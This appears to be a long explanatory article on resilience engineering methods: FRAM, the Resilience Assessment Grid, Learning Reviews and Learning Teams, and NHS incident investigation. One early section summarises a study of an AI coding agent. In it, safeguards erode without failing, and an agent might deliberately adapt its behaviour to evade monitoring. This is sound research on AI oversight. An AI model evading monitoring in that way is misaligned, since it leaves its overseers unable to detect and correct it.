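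*Strengths & Weaknesses*, a page on the method's own website, claims only that FRAM gives analysts clues about where to look. The evidence fits that description, and a hospital can often follow up the clues with little effort. The radiology department's computers would already record when each scan arrived, when the radiologist finished the report and when the ward opened it, so someone could check whether vague forms and busy evenings were more common among late cases than among punctual ones.

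### FRAM and AI agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and modelled it with six functions, including generating code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They decided against fault trees partly because fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have.

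The analysis produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken although none of them fails. In one, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and confirms what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. The radiology example has a similar weakness, because its two safeguards, the ranking and the telephone call, both depend on what the doctor wrote on the form.

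Carlucci and colleagues had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little, and they suggest extending the method for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology. Hollnagel's guide already lets analysts treat technology as variable when they have reason to, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Another of the four patterns poses a harder problem, because it depends on company policies and permissions drifting over weeks or months. The model treats setting them as a background function, which is supposed to stay constant. Under Hollnagel's rules, the analysts should move that function to the foreground and model how people write and maintain the policies.

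The researchers also used a language model to help find couplings and suggest patterns. This could make FRAM much less laborious, since Hollnagel's guide describes tracing how variability spreads as manual work. They warn that the model can skew which patterns people consider, and treat its results as candidates, not a complete list. A language model that has only documents to work from will tend to reproduce work-as-imagined. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis and have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in practice.

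They also point out that FRAM is meant for people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. If an agent were deliberately adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring, that assumption would be false, and a model of ordinary variability could miss the danger.

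## The four resilience abilities and attempts to measure them

A FRAM model covers one piece of work, such as reading a head scan. To judge how well a whole organisation copes with changing conditions, Hollnagel looks at four abilities: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) argues that every organisation needs each of them to some extent. He also calls them potentials, and warns in *Safety-II in Practice* (2017) that an organisation may have them but fail to use them when needed.

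### What each ability requires

Responding means knowing what to do and when to do it. Somebody has to detect that something has happened, recognise what it is, judge that it matters, and have the means to act in time. A response can fail at any of these steps. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, analysed software companies' reports on their own outages. In one outage, several engineers looked at the configuration changes that had caused the trouble and dismissed them as irrelevant. In another, the automation failed and the engineers struggled to restore the service by hand, because relying on automation had eroded their knowledge of how to do it.

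Monitoring means watching the organisation's own performance and its surroundings for changes that could soon affect the work. Hollnagel wants organisations to use leading indicators, which change before something goes wrong. A count of accidents is a lagging indicator because it changes only after an accident. Monitoring fails when nobody measures the right thing or when people cannot interpret what they measure. One of the software teams missed useful error messages among many unrelated ones from other systems. Another did not measure the part that failed and learned of the problem only when systems that depended on it broke down.

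Anticipating means considering developments beyond current operations, such as new technology, new laws or a change in what customers want. It requires some picture of the future, a decision about how far ahead to look, and a willingness to spend money preparing for something that may never happen. An organisation that assumes next year will resemble last year is likely to do it badly. At one of the companies, user growth overloaded several systems at once, and the engineers concluded that small inefficiencies add up at scale.

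Learning requires frequent opportunities, events similar enough to compare, and a way to confirm that people have learned. Hollnagel adds that if nobody's behaviour changes, probably nobody has learned anything. Sillito and Pope describe a lunch in 2018 at which engineers from a large technology company discussed a lesson from their latest incident report, "configuration is code". The engineers could not agree on what it meant for the company, and configuration changes were still causing incidents. In the 13 reports that Sillito and Pope analysed, the companies listed 50 lessons but attached a planned action to only 29. The companies may have recorded actions for some of the others elsewhere.

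### How the abilities depend on one another

Monitoring depends on learning. The team with the missing measurement found out what it should have been watching only by studying the outage. Hollnagel argues more generally that choosing good indicators requires understanding how the organisation works, and that without this understanding people rely on spurious correlations to pick them.

Responding also depends on the other abilities. In *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals*, Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) note that without adequate monitoring every event comes as a surprise, and that an organisation that does not learn keeps preparing for the same events. Anticipating helps more slowly, by getting people and equipment in place before anyone needs them.

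This dependence can make average scores misleading. An emergency department that learns a great deal but monitors almost nothing will discover most problems late, yet an average of the two scores would make it look moderately capable at both.

### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel's tool for assessing the abilities is the Resilience Assessment Grid, which he first called the Resilience Analysis Grid. It is a set of questions for each ability, which analysts reword to suit the organisation. Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of resilience potential*, count 64 questions on 39 topics in the general version. Three of Hollnagel's questions run, in substance:

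- Responding: for how complete a set of events does the organisation have a response ready?
- Monitoring: how does it establish that its indicators are valid?
- Learning: does it try to learn continuously, or only when something has happened?

People who know the work answer the questions, and the analysts turn the answers into ratings. In 2010 Hollnagel proposed six grades, from "excellent" to "missing". He asked raters to describe how the organisation typically works rather than score its recent accidents. The ratings go on a radar chart, with a spoke for each topic and a line joining the scores. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, offers a similar but simpler self-assessment sheet, with questions such as how an organisation makes sure its operations are not drifting from what it expects.

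Chuang and colleagues, who include Hollnagel, wrote a version for emergency departments with 38 questions, which takes about two hours. They could not agree on what "excellent" would mean, so they ranked the answers they collected from 1 to 4. A 4 is therefore the best of those answers and may not be very good. They tried a nearly final version on four senior members of staff at one private hospital, with these results for monitoring:

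| Monitoring topic | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| List of indicators | 4 |
| Characteristics of the indicators | 4 |
| Relevance | 1 |
| Frequency of measurement | 1 |
| Organisational support | 2 |
| Analysis | 3 |
| Validity | 3 |

A manager could see from this that the department has a full list of indicators but should ask whether they are relevant and measured often enough. The responding scores suggest a similar problem, with a 4 for the department's list of responses but a 1 for verification, which covers whether anyone routinely checks that the emergency plan would still work.

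Chuang and colleagues then summarised each ability as the percentage of the radar chart that its scores enclose. The department got 86 per cent for learning, 62 for responding, 56 for anticipating and 34 for monitoring. The enclosed area depends on which scores sit next to each other, so changing the order of the topics changes the result. The seven monitoring scores would enclose 45 per cent of the chart, not 34, if they were plotted in the order of the table. The researchers know this and advise users to keep the order fixed. They calculated an overall score from the four abilities in the same way and got 33 per cent, which is lower than the score for any of them.

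They offer that overall figure only as a convenient code, and warn that chief executives may like a single number because it makes the world look simple, which is "a dangerous illusion". The number does not show where the problems are or what to do about them. Hollnagel also thinks the right balance of abilities differs between organisations. A fire brigade needs to respond more than it needs to anticipate, while for a sales organisation anticipating may be just as important as responding. He prescribes no weights, so any total would depend on the weights someone chose.

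He meant the grid for comparing an organisation with its own past, not with other organisations, since there is no benchmark. Falegnami, Tomassi and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this in *Resilience Analysis Grid–Rasch Rating Scale Model for Measuring Organizational Resilience Potential*. They borrow a model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each organisation's ability on a common scale. They have tried it only on simulated data so far, so it remains to be seen whether real organisations fit the model.

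### A department rated twice

*The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) shows how managers might follow a profile over time. Staff at three outpatient clinics of a Danish hospital were surveyed in January 2021 and February 2022. They rated 25 statements from "never" to "always", including one about knowing when colleagues were under pressure and needed help. Hollnagel suggests repeating the grid every 6 to 12 months, or at whatever pace the organisation is changing, with a stable group of respondents.

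All four averages fell, by between 0.13 and 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Between the two surveys the department had gone through a reorganisation, the covid-19 pandemic and a nurses' strike, and its chief consultant thought the pressure explained the lower scores. That may be right, but with 44 respondents in the first year and 36 in the second, a standard test that treats the two years as separate samples cannot rule out chance for any of the falls. Half of the six middle managers did not answer the second time, which could also have shifted the averages.

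The individual statements were more useful. Staff gave low marks to flexibility in their schedules, freedom from interruptions, and time to follow up on their efforts and learn from them. Nurses rated their ability to take over one another's work at 2.4 in 2021, while physicians rated theirs at 3.1. In meetings about the results, staff explained that when a specialised nurse was ill, nobody else had the skills to step in. The department then proposed that at least two or three nurses know how to perform each test. It also proposed a joint telephone number to reduce interruptions and give staff more time to consult one another.

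Safi and colleagues conclude from the two charts that the department performed as required and avoided major destabilising circumstances. The charts cannot support this conclusion because they record what staff thought about the department's habits. Data on waiting times, cancelled appointments or harm to patients would be better evidence of how the department coped.

### Who answers, and whether they agree

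Averages can also hide disagreement. In the second Danish survey, managers gave 3.0 to the statement that plans are clearly communicated to staff, and nurses gave it 2.1. Only three managers answered, but one would expect a gap in this direction because managers announce the plans. Safi and colleagues also found that frontline staff were in a poor position to judge anticipation, which was mostly their managers' job.

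In *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness* (2019), Sakuda and Kitamura describe a related difficulty they had at a nuclear plant. The operators believed that predefined procedures could handle any anomaly, and were reluctant to rely on anything else. In one modified version of the grid, operators answered mainly about responding and monitoring, while staff who write the procedures answered mainly about learning and anticipating. This puts each question to someone who knows the answer, but a difference between, say, the monitoring and learning ratings may then be due to the different groups of raters.

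Chuang and colleagues report how closely three raters agreed on whether the questions were relevant, important and clear. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, rose from 0.38 for the first draft to 0.93 for the final version. But two researchers rated the hospital's answers and settled any differences by discussion, so the 0.93 does not show that two teams visiting the same department would produce the same profile. A change in a hospital's profile from one year to the next could therefore reflect differences between raters.

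Another common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is high when people who give one question a high rating tend to give the others high ratings too. Tierra-Arévalo, Pardo-Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction*, obtained an alpha of 0.914 from 13 people at a Spanish construction firm and call their questionnaire highly reliable. But alpha rises with the number of questions, and with 36 questions, an average correlation of about 0.23 between answers is enough to produce that figure. A high alpha also does not show that the respondents agreed with one another. All 13 were managers or safety specialists on a project with an average workforce of 65, so the sample included no builders.

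### Whether there are four abilities

The best statistical evidence comes from Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues, who surveyed 404 staff at three Portuguese hospitals about the management of their own health and safety at work. They used factor analysis to identify groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. The four groups they found matched Hollnagel's abilities and accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Alpha was above 0.8 for each group. A second analysis tested how well this grouping fitted the data and gave acceptable results (a comparative fit index of 0.925 and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.058).

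This support is weaker than it seems because the researchers ran the second analysis on the same 404 sets of answers that had suggested the grouping. They had also already removed 18 of the 47 questions, including any that belonged to more than one group. If the abilities depend on one another, some good questions should belong to more than one. The researchers also defined the groups using a method that assumes they are uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with Hollnagel's theory.

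The removals also changed what "monitoring" meant. They eliminated the questions about whether the hospital's safety indicators were appropriate, easy to understand and used to improve working conditions. Five of the six remaining questions concern whether activities such as inspections, medical examinations or refresher training happen regularly enough. A hospital could do well on those questions even if it monitored the wrong things.

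Other resilience questionnaires divide the subject differently, often into learning, awareness, flexibility and top management's commitment. Only learning is also one of the four abilities. The four abilities may be a sensible way to organise questions, but one survey designed around them cannot show that they are the natural divisions of resilience.

The profiles from these studies do not settle on a common pattern either.

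| Setting | Respondents | Scale | Responding | Monitoring | Learning | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department (Chuang and colleagues) | 4 | 0–100% | 62 | 34 | 86 | 56 |
| Danish clinics, 2021 (Safi and colleagues) | 44 | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| Danish clinics, 2022 (Safi and colleagues) | 36 | 1–5 | 2.66 | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Portuguese hospital A (Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues) | 169 | 1–5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
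| Portuguese hospital B | 115 | 1–5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Portuguese hospital C | 120 | 1–5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Spanish construction firm (Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues) | 13 | 0–5 | 3.09 | 1.99 | 2.12 | 1.80 |

Hollnagel wrote in 2010 that all organisations put some effort into responding, fewer monitor persistently, and very few seriously anticipate. The construction firm fits this pattern, but the Danish clinics scored highest on monitoring, and Portuguese hospital A scored as well on anticipating as on responding. The researchers used different questions and scales, so only the order of scores within each row means much, and even that depends on how demanding the questions were for each ability.

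### Whether the scores predict accidents or recovery

The link between high resilience scores and safety needs evidence. Hollnagel argued in 2010 that a resilient organisation is also a safe one, because nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, so more successes must mean fewer failures. Leveson's example of a chemical plant that meets its quota while poisoning its surroundings shows that an organisation can do both.

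None of the four studies in the table tested whether an organisation's score on the four abilities predicts later accidents. Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues list 23 earlier publications on the grid. They describe one as relating the abilities to measures of health care quality, but none as testing them against later accidents. Cantu, Tolk and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions and measurements of highly reliable/resilient organization implementations*, searched more widely for attempts to make organisations highly reliable. From more than 1,400 items, they found 34 that introduced changes and measured the outcomes, and they judged redesigned processes, training and reorganisation to be useful. This is some evidence that organisations can change, but it does not show that scores on the four abilities predict which organisations will have fewer accidents.

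Researchers could test this without much difficulty by rating many hospital departments and then counting staff injuries over the next two years. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.4, they would need about 47 departments. The three Portuguese hospitals might have had that many between them, but for ethical reasons they required anonymous questionnaires that did not identify departments, so the researchers could not have linked each department's scores to its injuries. Recovery is harder to study because serious disruptions are rare, although the pandemic disrupted nearly every hospital at once.

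For now, the grid is best used as a meeting agenda. Using it led the Danish clinics to a sensible plan for covering absent nurses, which would be worthwhile even if the scores predicted nothing.

### What Woods adds

David Woods, who founded the field with Hollnagel, approaches resilience from the other end, by asking what happens when events go beyond what an organisation can normally handle. The four meanings of the word that Cooper listed come from Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, and an emergency department can illustrate them:

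- It rebounds if it clears its backlog and returns to normal after a bad night.
- It is robust if it can absorb a disruption it has planned for, such as a power cut, for which it has a generator.
- It has graceful extensibility if its staff can stretch what they do when something surprises them, such as the loss of telephones and patient records together.
- It has sustained adaptability if it can still do this years later, after its staff, equipment and patients have changed.

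Woods develops the third meaning in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018). Its opposite is brittleness, a system's tendency to break down suddenly at the limit of what it can handle. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), he describes resilience as a set of capabilities for future action rather than a state that an organisation achieves. Hollnagel agrees that resilience is something an organisation does, but he asks people to rate how the organisation typically works, which directs attention away from that limit.

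Suppose that two emergency departments have 20 bays each. One usually has 15 occupied and the other 19. Both treat their patients promptly on a normal day, have the same emergency plans and give themselves the same scores. Then a coach crash brings in six patients, leaving the first department one bay short and the second five short. But if the second can take over a neighbouring clinic within ten minutes and borrow its nurses, it may cope better than the first, which has never had to ask for help. A profile of typical performance might not show how much spare capacity each department has or how readily each can extend it.

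This capacity also costs money. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of Woods's argument, explains that organisations build it, use it up and routinely trade it for efficiency. A hospital that cut its staffing to match average demand might keep good scores on the grid for a year or more while becoming much more brittle. The Danish profile barely changed between the two surveys, yet the chief consultant said clinicians felt more stressed than during the pandemic, because of the long waiting lists it had left.

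The contrast is only partial. Hollnagel's definition of resilience covers unexpected conditions, and he asks how long the organisation can sustain a response. The Danish statement about taking over colleagues' work is also close to Woods's idea. But an organisation does well on the question about which events it has a response ready for mainly by being robust, since nobody can list an event that surprises everyone.

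Woods's account is harder to turn into a questionnaire for the same reason. Records of very busy days might work better. A hospital could plot a department's waiting times against the number of patients present, and note when staff called for help and how soon it came. The department is stretching if waits lengthen steadily as it fills, but brittle if they jump at, say, the nineteenth patient, regardless of what staff report about ordinary days.

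## Learning Reviews and Learning Teams

Resilience profiles and records of busy days describe how an organisation usually copes, but after a death at work it also has to examine that one event. The US Forest Service developed the Learning Review for this purpose. Its investigators look for the conditions that made people's actions seem sensible to them at the time. A Learning Team is smaller and quicker. People who do a particular job meet with a facilitator to explain how they do it and propose changes. Much of what both methods examine is ordinary work, and a Learning Team can meet even when there has been no accident.

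### Why the Forest Service replaced its guide

From 2001, Forest Service investigators used a Serious Accident Investigation Guide. According to its 2005 edition, most accidents result from failures to follow established policies, procedures and controls. Ivan Pupulidy, a pilot who became one of the agency's investigators, led the design of its replacement and wrote most of the published history.

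Investigators were in the habit of blaming rule-breaking before the guide existed. Pupulidy (2020) recounts in *Self-Designing Safety Culture* that after 14 firefighters died in the South Canyon fire of 1994, investigators reported that the crews had not followed the Ten Standard Firefighting Orders. The team's human factors specialist refused to sign the report. The tenth order was "Fight fire aggressively, having provided for safety first". Often nobody can tell until afterwards whether a crew was aggressive enough or safe enough, so an investigator could find that order broken after almost any death.

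In 2007 Pupulidy led the inquiry into a fatal helicopter crash at the Norcross fire. The National Transportation Safety Board asked his team whether the cause was mechanical or human. The team found no mechanical failure, which under the guide left only human error. Instead, they listed the conditions that influenced people's decisions. Pupulidy reports that both leaders and firefighters welcomed the result.

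Firefighters had meanwhile become reluctant to talk. *The Transformation of Accident Investigation* (Pupulidy, 2015) describes a supervisor who had camped with 60 firefighters on a ridge above a smouldering fire without posting a lookout. The fire ran uphill in the night, and they escaped because one of them happened to be awake. He was so ashamed that he told nobody for 13 years. When he described it at a training session, 300 colleagues gave him a standing ovation. A 2009 protocol had made firefighters more reluctant to talk by giving criminal investigators first access to witnesses, although none of the criminal inquiries under the protocol led to charges.

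The usual justification for the change is the number of deaths. *The Learning Review* (Pupulidy and Vesel, 2017) states that the Forest Service lost over 400 wildland firefighters between 1995 and 2015, and that the investigations produced no substantive change in operations or policy. Pupulidy's 2020 article attributes over 400 deaths between 1994 and 2012 to the whole wildland firefighting community, which is more plausible because many other agencies fight these fires. In *Process Designed by ASEM Faculty Effects Change*, an interview published by UAB, the Alabama university where he teaches, he said 400 had died between 1992 and 2007. He said deaths had since dropped below five a year and credited the Learning Review with much of the drop. Without a count of the same group of firefighters before and after the change, these figures cannot show that the Learning Review saved lives.

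In 2012 Pupulidy and two colleagues began developing a replacement for the guide. They had to win over the agency's law enforcement officers, its safety office, and supporters of a gentler local method for less serious incidents. The first meeting nearly collapsed, so the organisers dropped their agenda and asked everyone to help draft principles. The Forest Service formally replaced the guide in 2014. According to Wildfire Today's *USFS to use new serious accident review system* (2014), the new process applied to incidents in which someone died or at least three people were hospitalised.

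### Five working principles

The meetings produced 12 principles, which later sessions reduced to five. In substance they are:

1. Employees mean well, and they work within the organisation's systems to meet its expectations.
2. Accidents can be a by-product of the uncertainty in complex systems.
3. Before an incident, managers are responsible for knowing how the organisation functions. Afterwards, the organisation is accountable for learning all it can.
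4. Actions and decisions are consequences, not causes.
5. Conditions shape decisions and actions, so people need to understand those conditions in order to change them or respond to them.

The fourth is wrong if taken literally, because a decision to send someone ahead alone may be both a consequence of short staffing and a cause of that person's death. It makes more sense as an instruction to investigators not to end the inquiry at the decision.

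The approach assumes that people do what makes sense to them at the time. No evidence could refute this, because an investigator can always imagine some reason for an action, and people also act from habit or by mistake. The premise is a reason to keep asking questions, so a reviewer who treats it as a finding has stopped too early.

Pupulidy and Vesel also want to correct a double standard. Organisations expect novices to follow the plan and experts to know when to change it. They reward an expert's improvisation when it works, but judge the expert by the novice's rules when it fails.

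### From the first interview to the final report

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Coordinated Response Protocol (CRP) and Learning Review (LR)* divides a Learning Review into four phases. In the first, the agency sends a trained team to the scene. The protocol coordinates this team with peer support, law enforcement and outside investigators, so that survivors face fewer interviews. After a fire trapped and injured Forest Service employees in California in September 2020, one such team handled both support and learning, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Dolan Fire learning review now available online* (2022).

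In the second phase, inquiry, the team collects as much information as it can without trying to explain it. The most practical instructions are in the *Guide to doing a learning review* (2023) from Te Tāhū Hauora, New Zealand's health quality agency, which recommends the method to hospitals. The guide calls for facilitators from outside the area where the harm occurred, who should not read through the clinical notes before the interviews. They ask about normal work first, including workarounds, and leave the event until near the end. They ask "what" and "how" rather than "why". If a nurse says the patient seemed "a little off", they ask what specifically gave her that impression.

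This ignorance is meant to keep the facilitators from collecting evidence for a theory they already hold. But a facilitator who does not know that a reading is alarming may not ask about it, so the agency allows facilitators to consult specialists when they interpret the records later.

The team then writes what Pupulidy calls a complex narrative, which presents conflicting accounts side by side. Suppose a captain remembers ordering a lookout to leave at six, but the lookout remembers an order to wait. A conventional report might adopt the captain's version and record that the lookout disobeyed. In a Learning Review, the team keeps both accounts and asks whether the two people knew they had understood the order differently. If the radio traffic was recorded, though, the team should also check the recording.

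The third phase is sensemaking and analysis. The team maps the important decisions and links each to whatever influenced it, such as fatigue, an earlier success or a missing radio channel. Te Tāhū Hauora suggests using sticky notes on a wall, with no categories at the start, so that people can rearrange them as they find connections. It warns against relying on a timeline alone, because this can lead people to focus their questions on what happened just before the harm.

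The links on the map represent influences rather than causes. Pupulidy and Vesel give the example of overtime pay. Firefighters had admitted that it affected their decisions and the risks they accepted, but investigators had trouble raising it because they could not prove a causal link. Once they called it an influence, the agency could discuss it. Saying that overtime influenced a decision is still a causal claim, but it requires less proof, so the map can also include influences that made no difference.

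Focus groups provide a partial check. People who do the same job but were not part of the event read the narrative and say whether they meet the same conditions in normal work. The team concentrates on the conditions they do meet and puts any that were peculiar to the accident in a separate category. This is the part of the method closest to Safety-II. It shows how common a condition is, but not whether it makes failure more likely. For example, a crew may be tired on nearly every fire, including those that end without an accident.

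The team also sorts conditions into those leaders cannot control, those they can change quickly, those that will take years to change, and those not worth changing. Field staff help it draft recommendations because, according to Pupulidy and Vesel, earlier investigators had proposed measures that were meaningless or impossible to carry out.

In the fourth phase, the team delivers its products to a review board. Crews get a narrative with open questions to discuss, and leaders get a document about the organisation. A good review shows what each person saw and was trying to do, where their accounts differ, and which conditions other people recognised from their own work. A single story with no differing accounts, or a map that nobody outside the team has examined, suggests that the team has done an ordinary investigation and called it a learning review.

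### The El Dorado fire

The El Dorado fire began in San Bernardino County, California, on 5 September 2020. By 17 September it was threatening the town of Angelus Oaks. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *El Dorado Fire Fatality 2020* describes a plan to protect the town with a burnout, in which crews burn the vegetation ahead of a fire to remove its fuel. Charlie Morton, a squad leader on a specialist crew, was scouting alone at about 7 p.m. when the fire overran him, according to Wildfire Today's *Reports released about fatality on the 2020 El Dorado Fire*. Searchers found his body more than four hours later, beside a fire shelter he had barely unfolded.

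The Forest Service published its reports about 15 months after the death. According to Firehouse's *CA Crew Boss was Trapped in 'Corner' Before Death*, the agency did not blame any one person, tactic or policy. Officials worried instead that its policies and culture, and a lack of experienced firefighters, might put others at risk too.

The U.S. Forest Service's *El Dorado Organizational Learning Report* takes its main theme from John Phipps, a deputy chief who had helped create the Learning Review. A week after the death, he told Congress that "the system is not designed for this", referring to the conditions that wildfire crews now routinely face. The review team identified several recurring themes behind the death, and focus groups confirmed that these were not limited to this fire. The main recommendation was to redesign the system for the conditions crews now face.

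The method is meant to move from one accident to normal work, as it did here, and a report on Morton's actions alone would probably not have done so. But a call to redesign the system gives little help to a squad leader who has to decide tomorrow whether to scout alone during a burnout. Wildfire Today noted that the organisational report left out the detail of what happened on the fire. It also contrasted the El Dorado narrative with a Forest Service review of the Cameron Peak fire, which listed 250 lessons. A crew is unlikely to remember 250 lessons either, so firefighters have to learn mostly from the narrative, and its value depends on whether crews discuss it.

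### How a Learning Team works

Todd Conklin, an American safety consultant who spent much of his career at Los Alamos National Laboratory, popularised Learning Teams as part of Human and Organizational Performance. In his usual format, the group meets twice. In the first session, participants describe how they do the work and what makes it difficult, and the facilitator holds off any discussion of solutions. The group then takes a break, often overnight, which practitioners call "soak time". During the break, participants remember things they left out or notice them on their next shift. In the second session, they add these and only then discuss what to change.

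In conference slides explaining the reasoning behind the format, the software engineer Kurt Andersen (2023) holds that the people closest to a problem know most about it, that groups identify and solve problems better than individuals do, and that putting more effort into understanding a problem leads to a better solution. The group's questions come from the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. In his version, the group also tries out its plans, watches the effect and refines them before sharing them more widely. This testing matters because people who know exactly what is wrong with a job can still be mistaken about what would improve it.

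Most of the participants should be people who do the job. An online guide, *How do you conduct a learning team*, describes a hypothetical meeting of technicians, supervisors and an engineer about near misses in equipment maintenance. The technicians reveal that they often skip steps because they lack time and don't have the tools at hand. Real technicians might not admit this in front of a supervisor. Te Tāhū Hauora has its facilitators interview staff without managers present, and a Learning Team could take the same precaution in its first session.

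The nurse's decision to buy her own stamps to post blood transfusion forms would be a good subject for a Learning Team, even though no patient was harmed. She could meet an administrator who handles the post and someone from the laboratory. In the first session they would trace a form from the request to the blood sample, and the stamps would probably come up. Between sessions, the administrator could count the waiting forms. In the second session they might propose that the clinic send urgent forms electronically, try it for a month, and compare how many days passed before patients gave a sample. If the delay did not shorten, they would have to look for another obstacle.

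Companies already use Learning Teams when there has been no accident. Andersen lists everyday and periodic Learning Teams as well as those that follow an event. *Implementing a learning team*, a DevOpsDays talk announcement, describes a team at LinkedIn that dealt with gaps in knowledge, process and skill between several groups. An executive there wanted answers that no single person had.

### Comparison with root cause analysis

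| | Root cause analysis | Learning Review | Learning Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find correctable causes and prevent a recurrence | Understand why actions made sense, and which conditions to change | Understand how people do a job, and improve it |
| Participants | Investigators, who interview witnesses | A trained team, the people in the event, and focus groups of their peers | People who do the work, with a facilitator |
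| Treatment of causes | Traces the event back to its root causes | Maps influences on decisions, and analyses causes for equipment | Looks for difficulties and trade-offs, with or without an event |
| Product | A report with causes and corrective actions | A narrative, a map, and separate documents for crews and leaders | Changes that the group tests and adjusts |

The Learning Review differs most from root cause analysis that is done badly. In OSHA's example of the oily puddle, the answer to the fifth "why" was a cut in the maintenance budget, which would also belong on a map of influences. The Learning Review also has to assume some causes, since recommending a change to overtime pay makes sense only if the change would affect what firefighters do.

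Pupulidy and Vesel present the Learning Review as a supplement to the traditional tools. They recommend the older methods for simple systems, such as a mechanical watch, and for complicated ones with backup parts. They reserve the Learning Review for complex systems, in which people adapt. The Forest Service abolished its old guide, but its investigators still use ordinary causal analysis on machinery.

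### Objections to the two methods

Some people object that nobody is accountable if actions are only consequences of conditions. Under the third principle, managers are still responsible before an accident, but afterwards the organisation is accountable only for learning, which is a weak sanction. A better reply is that people outside the review can deal with misconduct. Under the Forest Service's protocol, criminal and regulatory investigations run alongside the Learning Review. Te Tāhū Hauora quotes Conklin as saying, "You can blame, or you can learn. You can't do both." That may be true of one interviewer, but an organisation can give the two jobs to different people.

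But separation does not fully protect witnesses. Forest Service leaders agree not to use the results of local reviews of less serious incidents to punish anyone, but that agreement does not bind prosecutors or people suing the agency. Wildfire Today argued in 2014 that witnesses needed legal protection from both prosecution and lawsuits. Without it, a careful lawyer might advise a firefighter to say little even to a friendly review team.

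Asking people why something made sense also invites them to supply a flattering reason afterwards. Pupulidy and Vesel assume that all recollection is inaccurate, and record each account as one perspective. Conflicting accounts make it harder for one person's version to prevail, and Te Tāhū Hauora has facilitators then review clinical records, audits and staffing data. Its statement that sensemaking "removes the distorting effects of hindsight" goes too far, because the witnesses also know the outcome. The method is weakest when everyone present has the same interest, as in a crew that always skips a check. This problem is worse for a Learning Team that relies only on its members' descriptions, so somebody should watch the work before the second session.

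Mechanical failure is the easiest objection to answer. Asking why people's actions made sense to them at the time does not explain why an engine part broke, and Pupulidy calls conventional analysis critical for such failures. NWCG includes technical and mechanical assessments in the four phases, and the El Dorado review came with a separate report on protective equipment. But a Learning Team of operators may be unable to find a hidden crack, so it should call in an engineer or hand the problem over.

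The demand for findings is harder to satisfy. Wildfire Today objected in 2014 that causes and conclusions are among the most useful parts of an accident report, especially for firefighters early in their careers. When the site asked Pupulidy whether the new reports would include them, he replied that the reports would not include "traditional nonsense". That reply does not help a young firefighter who wants an expert to explain what went wrong. He did promise that the agency would publish the versions for leaders as well as those for the public. After 19 firefighters died at Yarnell Hill in 2013, investigators working under a different guide had kept causes and conclusions for an internal report.

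Families may want more than either report contains. In New Zealand, facilitators interview the patient and the family, at home if they prefer, and include their account in the narrative with those of the staff. Te Tāhū Hauora's *Engaging with consumers* says they have a right to know when something harmful has happened. Its *Event of harm review tool* (2025) is for people who write these reports, and the first criterion is whether those affected took a meaningful part in the review.

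But the agency also advises facilitators not to try to determine whether the harm was preventable, because asking this can create a culture of fear. It may be the only question that matters to a family, and a regulator needs an answer when deciding whether to act against a hospital. An organisation that adopts the Learning Review therefore still needs someone else, such as a coroner or an independent investigator, to answer it.

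## Do the new investigations produce better recommendations?

In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began moving its hospitals away from root cause analysis. Researchers have started to compare the recommendations from the older and newer kinds of investigation.

### Why England changed its method

England's previous policy, the Serious Incident Framework, required NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals or other services in an area) to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness. Trusts had 60 working days to finish a full report on a serious and complex case. The policy recommended root cause analysis, and 27 of the 29 mental health trusts that answered one survey named it as their main method.

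*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of that period. In one, only 28 per cent of staff who had reported an incident had heard what anyone did about it, and 60 per cent had seen similar incidents since. *Closing investigations* (2025), an interview study in six NHS organisations, found that the policy's emphasis on closing cases and grading harm often obscured what staff could have learned.

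NHS England published the replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), in August 2022. Trusts no longer have to investigate every harmful event. They choose which ones to investigate fully and use lighter methods for others, such as an after action review, in which the people involved discuss what happened. The framework also calls for trusts to involve patients, families and staff compassionately.

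NHS England recommends a systems-based approach for full investigations, in which investigators examine how the parts of the work interacted rather than looking for a root cause. The usual guide is the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which divides work into people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the immediate surroundings, and outside influences such as regulation.

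### How researchers grade a recommendation

One way to rank recommendations is by a hierarchy of controls, an idea from workplace safety. A measure ranks higher the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. Suppose that a ward stocks a concentrated drug that can kill a patient if a nurse injects it undiluted. The hospital has three kinds of remedy:

- Elimination or substitution: it stops stocking the concentrate, or buys the drug already diluted.
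- Design controls: it keeps the concentrate in a cabinet that will not open until a pharmacist approves the order.
- Administrative controls: it trains the nurses, rewrites the policy or puts up a warning.

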